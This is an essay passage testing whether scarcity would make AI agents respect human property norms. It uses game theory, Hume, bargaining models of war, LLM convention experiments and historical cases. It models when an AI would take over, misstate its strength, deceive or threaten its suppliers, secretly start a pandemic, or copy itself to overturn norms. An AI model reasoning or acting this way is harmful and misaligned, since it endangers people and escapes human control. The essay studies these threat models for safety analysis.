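Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damage, as corporations already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Each contract is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep making contracts as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 rounds, trade has brought each side 5,001, more than a successful attack would have. Ordinary penalties also begin to deter the AI, because it now has wealth and future business to lose.

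Their calculation ignores discounting. They say in a note that including it would generally just mean that more rounds are needed, but this is true only for very patient agents. With a discount factor of δ per round, an endless series of contracts is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is only 300 when δ is 0.99. Trade beats an attack worth 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

Frequent trade makes this threshold easier to meet. With a thousand contracts a year, a discount factor of 0.9994 per contract is equivalent to about 0.55 per year. Larger gains from each contract would also lower the threshold. In their appendix, Salib and Goldstein use a prize of 10 for attacking and a gain of 4 from each round of trade, which gives a threshold of only 0.6 for an endless series. The argument works when the gains from trade are large compared with what the AI could get by taking over.

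Even when trade is worth more, war remains an equilibrium. If each side expects the other to attack, each gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The less trade is worth, the more trust they need. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, an agent that sees a 50 per cent chance of being attacked expects 3,000 whether it trades or attacks, so it will trade only if it thinks peace is more likely than war. If trade is worth just 5,001, it will trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is less than one in a thousand. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting these rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

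Two studies offer some evidence that trade promotes peace. One found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. The other was a trial that gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, and afterwards they were more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they come from people with similar abilities, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would treat partners it was rapidly overtaking.

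Salib and Goldstein admit that giving an AI rights makes no difference if it can defeat humanity with almost no losses and gains nothing from trade: "We are dead either way." A moderately powerful AI might also use its earnings to become that powerful. They would try to prevent this by attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight.

Their proposal also supports the scarcity claim less than it seems to. It would change the law so that AIs have a stake in obeying it, and their later work on companies run by AIs has a similar aim. If they are right, scarce resources and existing norms are not enough to keep the peace, and people must first create new norms.

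### Why rational parties still fight

If war destroys things that both sides want, they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Economists and political scientists study such conflicts with a simple bargaining model. In an illustration that Salib and Goldstein use, humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80. Each therefore expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the AI between 40 and 60.

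Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that such a range exists whenever war is costly, whatever each side's chance of winning, though that chance determines where the range lies. If the AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it expects 64 from war, and the peaceful divisions give it between 64 and 84. If it is certain to win, they give it between 80 and 100.

Even when scarcity and the cost of conflict produce peace, the terms depend on what each side could take by force, so they may not follow existing norms. Suppose the law entitles the AI to 10, but it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. It expects 64 from fighting, so it won't accept 10. There are peaceful settlements, but none of them leaves existing property rights in place.

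Peace may also fail altogether. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states sometimes fight when both would do better to settle, and concluded that there are essentially two reasons. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose the AI knows that it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, but humans think the odds are even. They expect 40 from war, so they will offer the AI at most 60, and it wants at least 64. It could tell them how strong it is, but a weaker AI would claim the same to get a better deal, so they have little reason to believe it.

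The other reason is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose there are resources worth 100 to divide in each of the next five years, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance from next year. If humans attack now, they expect 56 a year, or 280 in total. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 64 a year from next year, which leaves them at most 36. Even if they get all 100 this year, their total is only 244, so they attack.

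Both sides would have preferred to divide the resources 60 to 40 for all five years, giving humans 300 and the AI 200. The AI expects only 120 from an immediate war, so it would promise to accept 40 a year. But humans know that next year it could expect 64 by fighting.

Some writers have suggested that war can also start because both sides want something that can't be divided. Powell (2006) argues that this too is a commitment problem. The two sides could draw lots for the prize without destroying anything, but they would need some way to make the loser accept the result.

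Goldstein applies Fearon's analysis to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) and argues that both problems are especially likely to arise. AI systems' abilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly, and it is hard to interpret how the systems work. He recommends better measurement, limits on how fast AI capabilities improve, more humanlike AI systems, and a role for AIs in democratic politics. The first problem also counts against the black-box claim, since not understanding what is inside an AI can make war more likely.

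Contracts can't fully solve the commitment problem. A court can make an AI pay for computing time or deliver a vaccine, but Salib and Goldstein point out that it can't enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, because no court would be left to hear the case if the AI broke that promise.

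## Where an AI agent's constraints differ from a person's

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that people respect property because their circumstances make this useful, and that they would stop if those circumstances changed enough. Scarcity is only one of the circumstances he listed. An AI agent could be short of resources without the others applying to it.

### Hume's conditions for justice

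In *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume compared people with other animals. A lion needs a lot of food but is strong enough to catch it, and a sheep is weak but can easily find grass. People have many needs and few natural means of meeting them, so they have to live together, where they can combine their strength, divide their work and help one another through bad luck.

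Living together exposes people's possessions to theft. A person's possessions are as useful to a thief as they are to her, whereas nobody can take away her peace of mind, and someone who injures her body gets no use out of it. There are also never enough possessions to satisfy everyone, and people are fairly selfish and generous mainly to family and friends. Hume concluded that justice, by which he meant chiefly respect for property, comes only from this limited generosity combined with scarcity. It doesn't require a contract, because people learn to leave one another's goods alone when they see that others do the same, just as two men can row a boat together without promising each other anything.

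Hume came close to making the black-box claim. Greed leads people to steal, but he thought it also holds them back, because they gain more by keeping the peace. To explain the origin of society, he therefore had to consider only one fact about people's internals, "the degrees of men's sagacity or folly", and not whether they are good or wicked.

Hume tested this account in *Of Justice*, a section of his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, by changing one circumstance at a time, and his cases show that scarcity supports norms only while it is moderate. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, people would have no use for property, just as nobody now claims to own the air. People would also stop following the rules if they were desperate. After a shipwreck, survivors seize whatever might save them without asking whose it is, and people in a starving city will not die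 out of respect for property.

Hume also considered differences in strength. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to ever resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that justice would not restrain us. They would keep their possessions only with our permission, and their only protection would be our "compassion and kindness". He said that this is plainly how we stand towards animals, and that Europeans had dropped all restraints of justice towards "Indians" because they imagined they were just as superior to them. Finally, he considered beings who could each survive and reproduce without help. They would have no reason to respect one another's claims, because they would get nothing in return.

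The philosopher John Rawls later restated Hume's conditions as the *circumstances of justice*, which make cooperation possible and necessary. In these circumstances, people share a territory, resources are moderately scarce, and people's different plans lead to conflicting claims. Their powers are similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest, and others can join together to block any one person's plans.

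Rawls did not think that every bargain struck in these conditions is just. In an example from R. B. Braithwaite, a trumpeter and a pianist disturb each other's playing. Braithwaite's analysis gave the trumpeter 26 evenings and the pianist 17, because the trumpeter would rather both play at once than neither, while the pianist would prefer silence. Rawls objected that dividing things according to who can make the better threat isn't justice.

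The main objection to the scarcity claim is that an agent outside the circumstances of justice may have no self-interested reason to be just, however scarce its resources are. If an AI became far stronger than people, we would be in the position of Hume's weak creatures. Our safety would then depend on whether the AI was kind, which is a fact about its internals.

### Constraints that an AI agent may lack

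Punishment works on people partly because they have only one life. Suppose an AI agent can gain 10 by stealing, and the authorities catch 40 per cent of thieves and delete them. If the agent values its survival at 50, its expected loss from stealing is 20, so it does better to obey. But if it can be restored from a backup and loses only 5 when that happens, its expected loss is 2, so it does better to steal.

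The ability to make copies can also make an agent more careful. If customers treat a thousand copies as one business, all of them can lose trade when one steals. If the thief gains 10 and each copy loses 1, the total loss is 1,000. But this deters theft only if customers can tell which agents are copies and each copy cares about the others. Omohundro pointed out that such concern depends on an agent's goals. A chess robot that values only the games its original program plays on its original hardware will be very protective of that machine. One that also values its copies' games will worry less about losing a few copies. Copies with the same goals may also coordinate easily, which makes it harder for others to block their plans.

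A fast agent may experience a punishment as more distant than a person does. Suppose an agent thinks 100 times as fast as a person and discounts payoffs by 1 per cent for each month of its own thinking time. If a court imposes a fine of 10 one month after the offence, the fine is 100 of the agent's own months away and counts as only 3.7. For a person who discounts at the same monthly rate, it counts as 9.9. Speed can also support norms, because agents that trade thousands of times a day quickly lose business if they cheat, and other programs can monitor them at the same speed. But this works best between AIs, because an AI that deals with people has to wait for them.

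An AI's lifespan could make it either more or less patient than a person. Thompson describes a patient, ageless AI, but developers keep replacing today's models and eventually withdraw them. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.95 but a 50 per cent chance of being gone by the next period. It values a payoff in that period at 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, of its face value. That is just below the 0.5 that Thompson's AI needed in the earlier example to prefer skimming to taking everything.

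How much replacement matters again depends on what the agent wants. If it wants paperclips to exist, no matter who makes them, it will still care about what happens after it is withdrawn. If it cares only about its own output, it has less to lose as its withdrawal approaches.

AI agents also lack bodies that can fall ill. Someone who poisons a river may have to drink from it, and someone who releases a deadly virus may catch it, but an AI faces neither risk. Critics of the scarcity claim imagine an AI with human business partners who keep interfering in its work. Suppose its wealth is 100 and would double if a pandemic killed the partners. Suppose also that there is a 40 per cent chance that investigators would trace the pandemic to the AI and take everything it has. The AI expects 0.6 × 200, or 120, from secretly starting the pandemic, compared with 100 from doing nothing.

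Fearon's point that both sides should prefer a settlement to a damaging fight is not very reassuring here, because the settlement would be a ransom. The AI would have to reveal its plan to demand payment, and once people had paid, it or another AI could demand more. Defenders of the scarcity claim reply that, in the near future, a pandemic would cause a recession and provoke the survivors, who would still control most of the physical world.

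Having no body also removes some motives for crime. Hunger drives the people in Hume's besieged city to break the rules, but an AI that can pause for a month without harm doesn't face that pressure. An AI that shuts down for good when it can't pay for computing power, however, might have just as strong a motive to break them.

The strongest reason to expect AI agents to follow human rules for now is that they depend on people to make their chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres. Like the people in Hume's comparison with the lion, today's agents need a great deal and can provide very little of it for themselves. But an agent can keep its suppliers working by deceiving or threatening them as well as by paying them. An agent that gets all its chips and power from one company has a reason to please that company, but perhaps no reason to respect anyone else's property. And each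 job that machines take over makes the agent less dependent on people, and so closer to Hume's self-sufficient beings.

The last difference is that an AI may be able to turn resources into more ability. A rich person still has one brain and 24 hours in a day, whereas an AI can buy more chips and run more copies of itself. If an AI starts with resources of 1 while everyone else has 100, and its resources double every year while theirs stay the same, it will have 128 after seven years. So the AI may have more than everyone else within a few years of the two sides agreeing on rules that suited their original positions.

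An AI that could invent new sources of energy would have less need to take energy from others. But in Hume's imagined case of abundance, property is unnecessary because everyone already has more than they want. An AI whose goal has no upper limit can never have more than it wants.

Omohundro suggested a technical way to protect resources from stronger agents. An owner could store energy in a form that is useless without a secret key, and delete the key if anyone attacked. Other agents would then do better to buy the energy than to seize it. In Hume's terms, this would make a possession more like a person's body, which an attacker can damage but not use. The method wouldn't help if the attacker wanted the land under the power station, or could force the owner to hand over the key.

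### Would AIs learn to respect property?

Some defenders of the scarcity claim think this objection overstates the role of human biology. They argue that people adopted property rights, contract law and banks because these institutions made cooperation easier, and only later came to feel that they ought to respect property and honour contracts. On this view, our inborn motives are more basic, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees to one at 10. If respect for property is a learned solution to a coordination problem, rational AIs that face the same problem should learn it too.

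These defenders similarly say that people rarely cheat because they rarely gain from it, and that cheating spreads when people do gain from it. For example, students started using ChatGPT to cheat because it worked. Schools might respond by supervising students' work, which would make honesty the better policy again.

Critics reply that this leaves out an important motive, most people's strong inborn desire for the approval of those they respect. People learn which norms to follow, but the wish to fit in is part of human nature. Most of us therefore never seriously consider theft or fraud, let alone work out our chances of getting away with it. This wish also makes norms easier to enforce. If 99 per cent of people feel that a norm is right, they will shame and punish the other 1 per cent even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off, and honest police officers and judges are fairly easy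 to find. If nobody cared about norms for their own sake, someone would have to monitor the police, and those monitors would need monitoring too.

In the laundry room, a neighbour who confronts a queue-jumper may lose half an hour and make an enemy, while all eight households share the benefit. She may leave the job to someone else if she cares only about her own interests, but if she is indignant she will do it anyway, which makes her threat to confront queue-jumpers credible. Purely calculating AIs might have fewer credible sanctions than a human community with the same written rules.

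Omohundro observed that even human sociopaths usually follow social norms, because society monitors and punishes antisocial behaviour. This is good evidence that agents can obey rules without caring about them. But sociopaths are a small minority, and most of the people who monitor and punish them do care about the rules.

Hume's account supports both sides of this question. Hume thought self-interest leads people to set up rules of property, but that in a large society they easily lose sight of this interest. Sympathy with the victims of injustice, upbringing and concern for reputation then help keep them honest. A clever AI might see its long-term interest more clearly than people do. But the *Treatise* also concedes that a single just act can be against a person's own interest, even though everyone gains from the whole system, so a clever AI might also be better at spotting thefts that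 would leave the system intact.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could keep promises that benefit it without the sense of honour that leads some people to keep costly ones. Similarly, it could seek out useful information without feeling anything like the curiosity that leads people to learn. Current models do pick up human norms from their training text, but in that case their honesty comes from training and has little to do with scarcity.

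Defenders of learned respect expect AIs to adopt these motives if they face problems and situations similar to those people face. An AI that can copy itself, outgrow its rivals and survive without human help may not be in a similar situation.

One defender of the scarcity claim argues that AIs would respect the property of weaker agents because they too will "get old". Every AI becomes obsolete when better ones arrive. If AIs took everything humans own, they would help establish a norm that later AIs could use against them. People protect the elderly partly because they expect to be old themselves one day.

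A critic objected that a rational AI would steal anyway if it could get away with it, because one theft would barely affect the norm. The defender replied that ordinary laws deal with individual theft, while the argument about age concerns a collective decision, like a society voting to confiscate the wealth of everyone over 90. Nobody could get away with that alone, so the AIs would have to decide together whether they wanted such a norm.

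This answers the critic's objection, but the argument works only for patient AIs. Suppose each AI would gain 10 now by joining in but lose 50 when it became obsolete 20 periods later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later loss counts as 17.9, so the AI refuses. At 0.9, it counts as only 6.1, so the AI joins in. To have reason to refuse, an AI must also believe that later AIs will follow its example. If it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance of this, the expected loss falls from 17.9 to 9, and even the more patient AI joins in.

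AIs could also choose a narrower norm that protects obsolete AIs but not people. Hume thought that rules of justice extend only as far as they are useful and "lose their force when carried one step farther". On his account, there is no reason to think AIs would include people if they gained nothing from it.

The same defender argues that as people become weaker, AIs will have less reason to harm them, just as hunter-gatherers are rarely an obstacle to anyone's plans today. One reply is that we harm wild animals without hostility, by clearing forests and building on the land. The defender answers that, unlike animals, people can negotiate, plan and organise, and might enhance their abilities to keep up with AI. But Hume's weak creatures were rational too, and being able to negotiate doesn't help much if we have nothing to offer or threaten with.

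### The opposite conclusion from the same premise

Philosophers looked for reasons that all agents share long before anyone worried about AI. Nathaniel Sharadin gives the example of Immanuel Kant in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On a common reading, Kant argued that people have a reason to want a world in which people help one another, because their abilities are limited and they will sometimes need help whatever their goals are. This argument resembles the scarcity claim, and it depends on the agents having limited abilities.

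Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence begins in a similar way but reaches a conclusion that is bad for humans. He assumes that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. A superintelligent agent might therefore want only to calculate digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate anyone who threatened it. Bostrom accepts that we might be able to set up conditions in which the agent does best by promoting human welfare. But its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

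Omohundro expects an agent that wants someone else's resources to trade, manipulate, steal or dominate, depending on how strong it thinks the owner is. If it doesn't believe it could take over the other agent, he expects it to seek peace, because it stands to lose from a conflict. So he agrees with the scarcity claim when agents are roughly equal in strength, but disagrees when one is much stronger.

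Sharadin doubts that most agents would want unlimited resources. Bostrom's argument assumes that extreme resources would *promote* almost any goal, which we might take to mean that they make success more likely. But Sharadin points out that we have to say what we are comparing them with, and we can't always compare an action with doing nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing more. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

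Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. Doing *A* rather than *B* promotes a goal *G* when

pr(*G* | *A*) > pr(*G* | *B*),

where pr(*G* | *A*) is the probability of achieving *G* if the agent does *A*.

Having extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but this is worrying only if an agent has to choose between the two. Sharadin says that calling this a reason to take extreme resources is like saying Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, when we mean that he has a reason to eat people rather than poison. It would be much more worrying if almost every agent had a reason to take extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but many goals provide no such reason. If you want to buy a stick of gum, you are just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. We could also make it rare for agents to face a choice between everything and nothing,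 for example by giving every agent, human or artificial, a basic income.

The gum example works because one purchase achieves the whole goal, but an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could always use another computer. Sharadin replies that we have no reason to expect most superintelligent agents to have goals like this, and that picking at random from all possible goals does not make such goals the majority. He cites Gallow's formal analysis of the assumptions that result would require. But developers don't pick goals at random. A company that builds an agent to earn money will probably want it to earn as much as it can, so goals without an upper limit may be common among real AI agents even if they are rare among possible ones.

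Even an agent with a modest goal might have some reason to want more resources, because success is never certain. Suppose it wants some gum, and has a 99 per cent chance of getting it with one dollar and a 99.9 per cent chance with a million. By Sharadin's test, having the million promotes the goal. He thinks such reasons are probably very weak, though, and a small risk can outweigh them. If stealing the million brought a 1 per cent chance of arrest on the way to the shop, the agent's chance of getting the gum would be 0.99 × 99.9, or about 98.9 per cent, so it would do better to use the dollar.

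Sharadin's argument is also a problem for the scarcity claim. An agent that wants only a stick of gum has little reason to follow or break the rules once it has bought one, because it has what it wants and losing future trade wouldn't hurt it. The scarcity claim holds only for agents that want more in the future, and those agents also have the most to gain by seizing power.

### Trade or takeover?

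An agent that needs resources will trade or try to take over depending on how likely a takeover is to succeed and how much the agent values having more. Suppose all the resources are worth 100. The agent can get 20 for certain by trading under existing rules, or it can try to seize everything, which gives it 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let *u*(*x*) be the value it places on having resources worth *x*, with *u*(0) = 0. It will try to seize everything if its chance of success is greater than *u*(20)/*u*(100).

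| Agent's goal | *u*(20) | *u*(100) | Tries to seize everything if its chance of success is |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, with each unit worth the same | 20 | 100 | above 20 per cent |
| More is better, but each extra unit adds less (*u* is the square root of *x*) | 4.5 | 10 | above about 45 per cent |
| A project that needs 10 units | 1 | 1 | never high enough |
| A project that needs 90 units | 0 | 1 | above zero |

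People can reduce the chance that an agent's attack succeeds by guarding power stations, watching for theft and making sure that no single AI becomes much stronger than everyone else. If they keep that chance at 10 per cent, the agents in the first three rows will all trade, so people don't need to know which kind they are dealing with. The black-box claim is most plausible in this case. At 30 per cent, the paperclip maker will attack while the agents in the second and third rows still trade, so people would need to know.

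The agent that needs 90 units will attack if it has any chance of success. It is rational and its resources are scarce, but 20 units are useless to it, so the threat of losing them doesn't deter it. To prevent this, people would have to make success impossible, offer it at least 90 units, or find out what it wanted before it acted.

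## Which norms scarcity has produced among people

An agent that finds a takeover too risky still needs a rule for sharing scarce things with others. According to the scarcity claim, it will use the rule already in force, but game theory suggests that many rules are compatible with scarcity.

### Many rules can last

Two tenants, Ann and Bob, want the washing machine at the same time every Saturday. Each can wait for their slot on the sign-up sheet or jump the queue. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both jump, each gets 1. If only one jumps, that tenant gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single week, each does better by jumping whatever the other does, as in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma. But Ann and Bob face this choice every week, so they can agree on a rule, and each can threaten to jump every week from then on if the other breaks it.

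Ann and Bob could agree that both always wait, which gives each of them 3 a week. They could also agree that Bob always waits and Ann jumps the queue every third week, which gives Ann an average of 3.67 a week and Bob 2. Bob would prefer the equal rule, but at a discount factor of 0.9 he still does better by keeping the unfair one than by breaking it. Even counting from a week in which he gets nothing, his payoffs from keeping it are worth 18.9 today. If he breaks it, he gets at most 5 once and then 1 a week forever, which is worth 14 today.

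Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem*, because it circulated among them before anyone published it. If a game goes on indefinitely and the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce almost any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on her. For Ann and Bob, that minimum is 1.

The folk theorem is a problem for the claim that scarcity makes any rational agent follow existing norms. Patience gives an agent a reason to keep to a norm, but it also increases the number of norms that could last, including unfair ones. Jumping the queue every week also remains an equilibrium, however patient the people involved are.

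The biologist John Maynard Smith helped develop a simpler model of conflict over one scarce thing, the *hawk–dove game*. Two agents compete for a prize worth 4, and each can fight or yield. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury worth −6, so each expects (4 − 6)/2 = −1. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they share the prize and get 2 each. When the agents cannot tell their roles apart, the population settles into a state where each agent fights two-thirds of the time, on average, and gets an average of only 0.67 per meeting.

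Suppose that one of the two already holds the prize and the other is a newcomer. They can follow the rule "the owner keeps it", so that owners fight and newcomers yield. An agent that is the owner in half its meetings gets 4 in those and 0 in the rest, for an average of 2. Neither gains by breaking the rule while the other follows it, because a newcomer who fights expects −1 instead of 0, and an owner who yields gets 2 instead of 4.

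But the rule "the newcomer takes it" also gives each agent 2 on average, and it is stable for the same reasons. Scarcity and the danger of injury give agents a reason to settle on some rule, but they don't determine which. People mostly use versions of the owner rule, perhaps because owners tend to value their things more or because constant handovers waste effort. Yet a wasteful rule can last. If each handover lowers the newcomer's payoff by 1, the newcomer rule gives an average of only 1.5, but an owner who alone resists it expects −1 instead of 0.

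### Joining people who already agree

This stability provides the best argument for existing norms. Suppose a single AI agent joins a large population in which everyone follows the owner rule, and it is the owner in half its meetings:

| AI agent's strategy | Payoff as owner | Payoff as newcomer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the owner rule | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always fight | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Always yield | 2 | 0 | 1 |
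| Follow the newcomer rule | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The agent does best by following the local rule, whatever it wants the prize for. People face similar pressure. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that the first people to depart from a norm often end up worse off, even when others share their reasons for changing it.

But an agent with a backup has less to lose in a fight. If an injury lowers its payoff by only 1, it expects 1.5 from fighting as a newcomer and averages 2.75 by always fighting. Its neighbours still expect −1 when they fight back, so they would do better to yield.

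An agent may also follow a rule even though it would do better under another. An agent that arrives with few possessions might be the newcomer in nine meetings out of ten. It would then average 0.4 under the owner rule and 3.6 under the newcomer rule, at least until it had things of its own to lose. It can't change the rule alone, but a large enough group might be able to.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large such a group has to be. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed, but every group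 quickly settled on one name.

The researchers then added people who always used a different name. When these committed players made up less than 25 per cent of a group, on average only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. When they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed player was enough to change the outcome.

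A quarter of the players can get a new name adopted even when everyone wants to match the majority, because players judge what the majority does from memory. Their behaviour fitted a model in which they remember about 12 rounds. The chance that most of a player's last 12 partners used the new name is about 1 in 1,500 if 15 per cent of her partners use it, and about 1 in 70 if 25 per cent do. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a few early switches can lead to many more.

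Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25 per cent threshold to hold everywhere. Simulations of 1,000 agents in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* gave a similar range, with a new behaviour never spreading when fewer than 19 per cent of agents were committed to it and spreading quickly above 25 per cent. But players have little reason to defend a name for a face, and owners would probably resist a change to a property rule much harder because they would lose their possessions.

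Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had AI language models play a similar game. In most of their tests, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and each chose a letter. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a shared letter, usually within 15 rounds, and even groups of 200 reached agreement.

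When the agents had only two letters to choose from, Q and M, the groups strongly favoured one of them. A single Llama 3.1 agent with no memory of earlier rounds chose M about 51 per cent of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M, because small biases in how they responded to their early successes and failures built up over time. The researchers then started groups that already agreed on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The number of committed agents needed to overturn the agreement varied widely:

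| Model | Group size | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 played under the same rules in groups of the same size, but changing the favoured letter took 5 committed agents with one model and 16 with the other. This counts against the black-box claim, because an observer who knew only the agents' situation couldn't have predicted which norm they would adopt or how firmly they would hold it.

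These models date from 2023 and 2024, but *Indirect tipping* (2026) also finds that the threshold varies with the model, the competing conventions and the size of the group, though it levels off in large groups. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that language models are unreliable in simulations of society. That is a serious problem for predicting what people will do, but it matters less here because Ashery and colleagues were studying the AI agents' own behaviour.

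An AI that can copy itself could form a committed group without persuading anyone. If 100 copies joined a market of 300 traders, they would make up a quarter of the traders. So the argument that a lone newcomer should follow the local convention may not apply to AI agents for long, unless the existing traders can limit how many copies join.

### Property in the forest and the goldfields

In a few historical cases, something became scarce and people had to decide who could take it. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that people create property rights once the benefits outweigh the trouble of setting them up. His main example was the Montagnais, an Indigenous people who hunted in the forests of Quebec and Labrador. Before the fur trade, they hunted mainly for their own food and clothing. One family's hunting did the others little harm, and nobody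 divided up the forest.

European traders then made furs much more valuable. Families hunted more, and each family's catch left fewer animals for the rest. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the families had fairly stable hunting territories, which they marked by cutting signs into trees. A starving hunter could still kill a beaver in another family's territory if he left the fur and the tail. Demsetz contrasted this with the southwestern plains, where people did not develop similar rights. Animals there were less valuable to traders and wandered so widely that territories would have been hard to maintain.

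This example supports the idea that scarcity leads people to create norms, but not that it leads them to follow existing ones. The Montagnais already had a norm of open hunting, and they replaced it when furs became valuable enough to make overhunting a problem. Demsetz's account is better at explaining why territories would be worth having than how families agreed on them. Beaver numbers fell despite the new norm, and the economist John McManus argued in 1972 that its exception for hungry hunters was part of the reason.

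The California gold rush is a more violent example. Workers found gold in January 1848, as the United States was taking California from Mexico. In February the American military governor abolished the Mexican rules on mining claims, and Congress didn't replace them for years. Many of the soldiers who might have kept order deserted to look for gold. In *Might Makes Rights* (1981), the economist John Umbeck examined how the miners divided the land among themselves.

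The miners in each camp met and agreed on rules, which typically limited the size of a claim and required its owner to keep working it. The camp would help him drive off anyone who tried to take it. Although most miners carried guns, Umbeck found that they seldom fought over land. He reasoned that a miner would accept an agreement only if it gave him at least as much as he could hold by force. Because guns made the miners about equally dangerous, he expected them to agree on plots of roughly equal value, with smaller claims where the ground was richer, and the camps' records fitted this prediction.

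Umbeck's explanation also suggests that people who can't defend a claim are likely to lose it. Many camps excluded Mexican or Chinese miners, and in 1850 the state began to charge foreign miners 20 dollars a month. The miners also ignored Native Californians' rules about the use of the land. The non-Native population grew from about 15,000 in 1848 to more than 200,000 in 1852. Disease, hunger and killings reduced the Native population from perhaps 150,000 in the 1840s to about 30,000 by 1870. The miners were rational enough to make peace with one another, but they had no need to follow the norms they found there, as Hume's conditions would lead us to expect when one side is much stronger.

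### Do people need an outside enforcer?

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that agreements like the miners' could not last without a government. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that two people who want the same thing, and can't both have it, become enemies. Even a weak person can kill a strong one by stealth or with help, so nobody is safe. Promises don't make them safe, because whoever keeps his side first can't be sure that the other will keep his. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", Hobbes wrote, and he concluded that people should submit to a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who breaks a covenant.

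Hobbes also replied to a "fool" who thinks it is sometimes reasonable to break a promise. He argued that people need allies to survive, and that others will accept a known promise-breaker as an ally only by mistake. This argument is close to the scarcity claim, and it also fails for an agent that can hide what it did or doesn't need allies.

The biologist Garrett Hardin reached a similar conclusion about shared resources in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but does 1.5 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, or 0.15, so he gains 0.85 by adding the cow. If all ten herders add one, each gains 1 but loses 1.5, leaving him 0.5 worse off. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail because people who ignored them would do better than those who listened. He recommended private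 property or public regulation, which he summed up as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that the users of a *commons*, a shared resource that each user can deplete at the others' expense, don't always need an outsider to save them. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) collects cases in which users had managed a commons for decades or centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A village official who caught an offender could keep half the fine, which gave him a reason to look.

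Fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, developed a system more like the laundry sheet. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best places to fish. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a list of named locations far enough apart that their nets didn't interfere. Each September they drew lots for starting places, and each boat then moved one place along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. If someone fished in the wrong place, the fisher whose turn it was would notice and object, and the others would support him because they wanted their own turns protected.

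Ostrom found eight features that most of the long-lived commons shared and called them design principles:

| Design principle | How it might look in the laundry room |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource, and on what it includes | Only the eight households may use the machine |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | A slot lasts as long as a wash, and heavy users pay more for repairs |
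| Most users can help to change the rules | The households vote on the sheet |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | The next tenant on the sheet checks who is washing |
| Punishments that start small and grow | A warning, then a lost slot, then a lost month |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A short meeting on the stairs |
| Outside authorities let users make their own rules | The landlord doesn't overrule the sheet |
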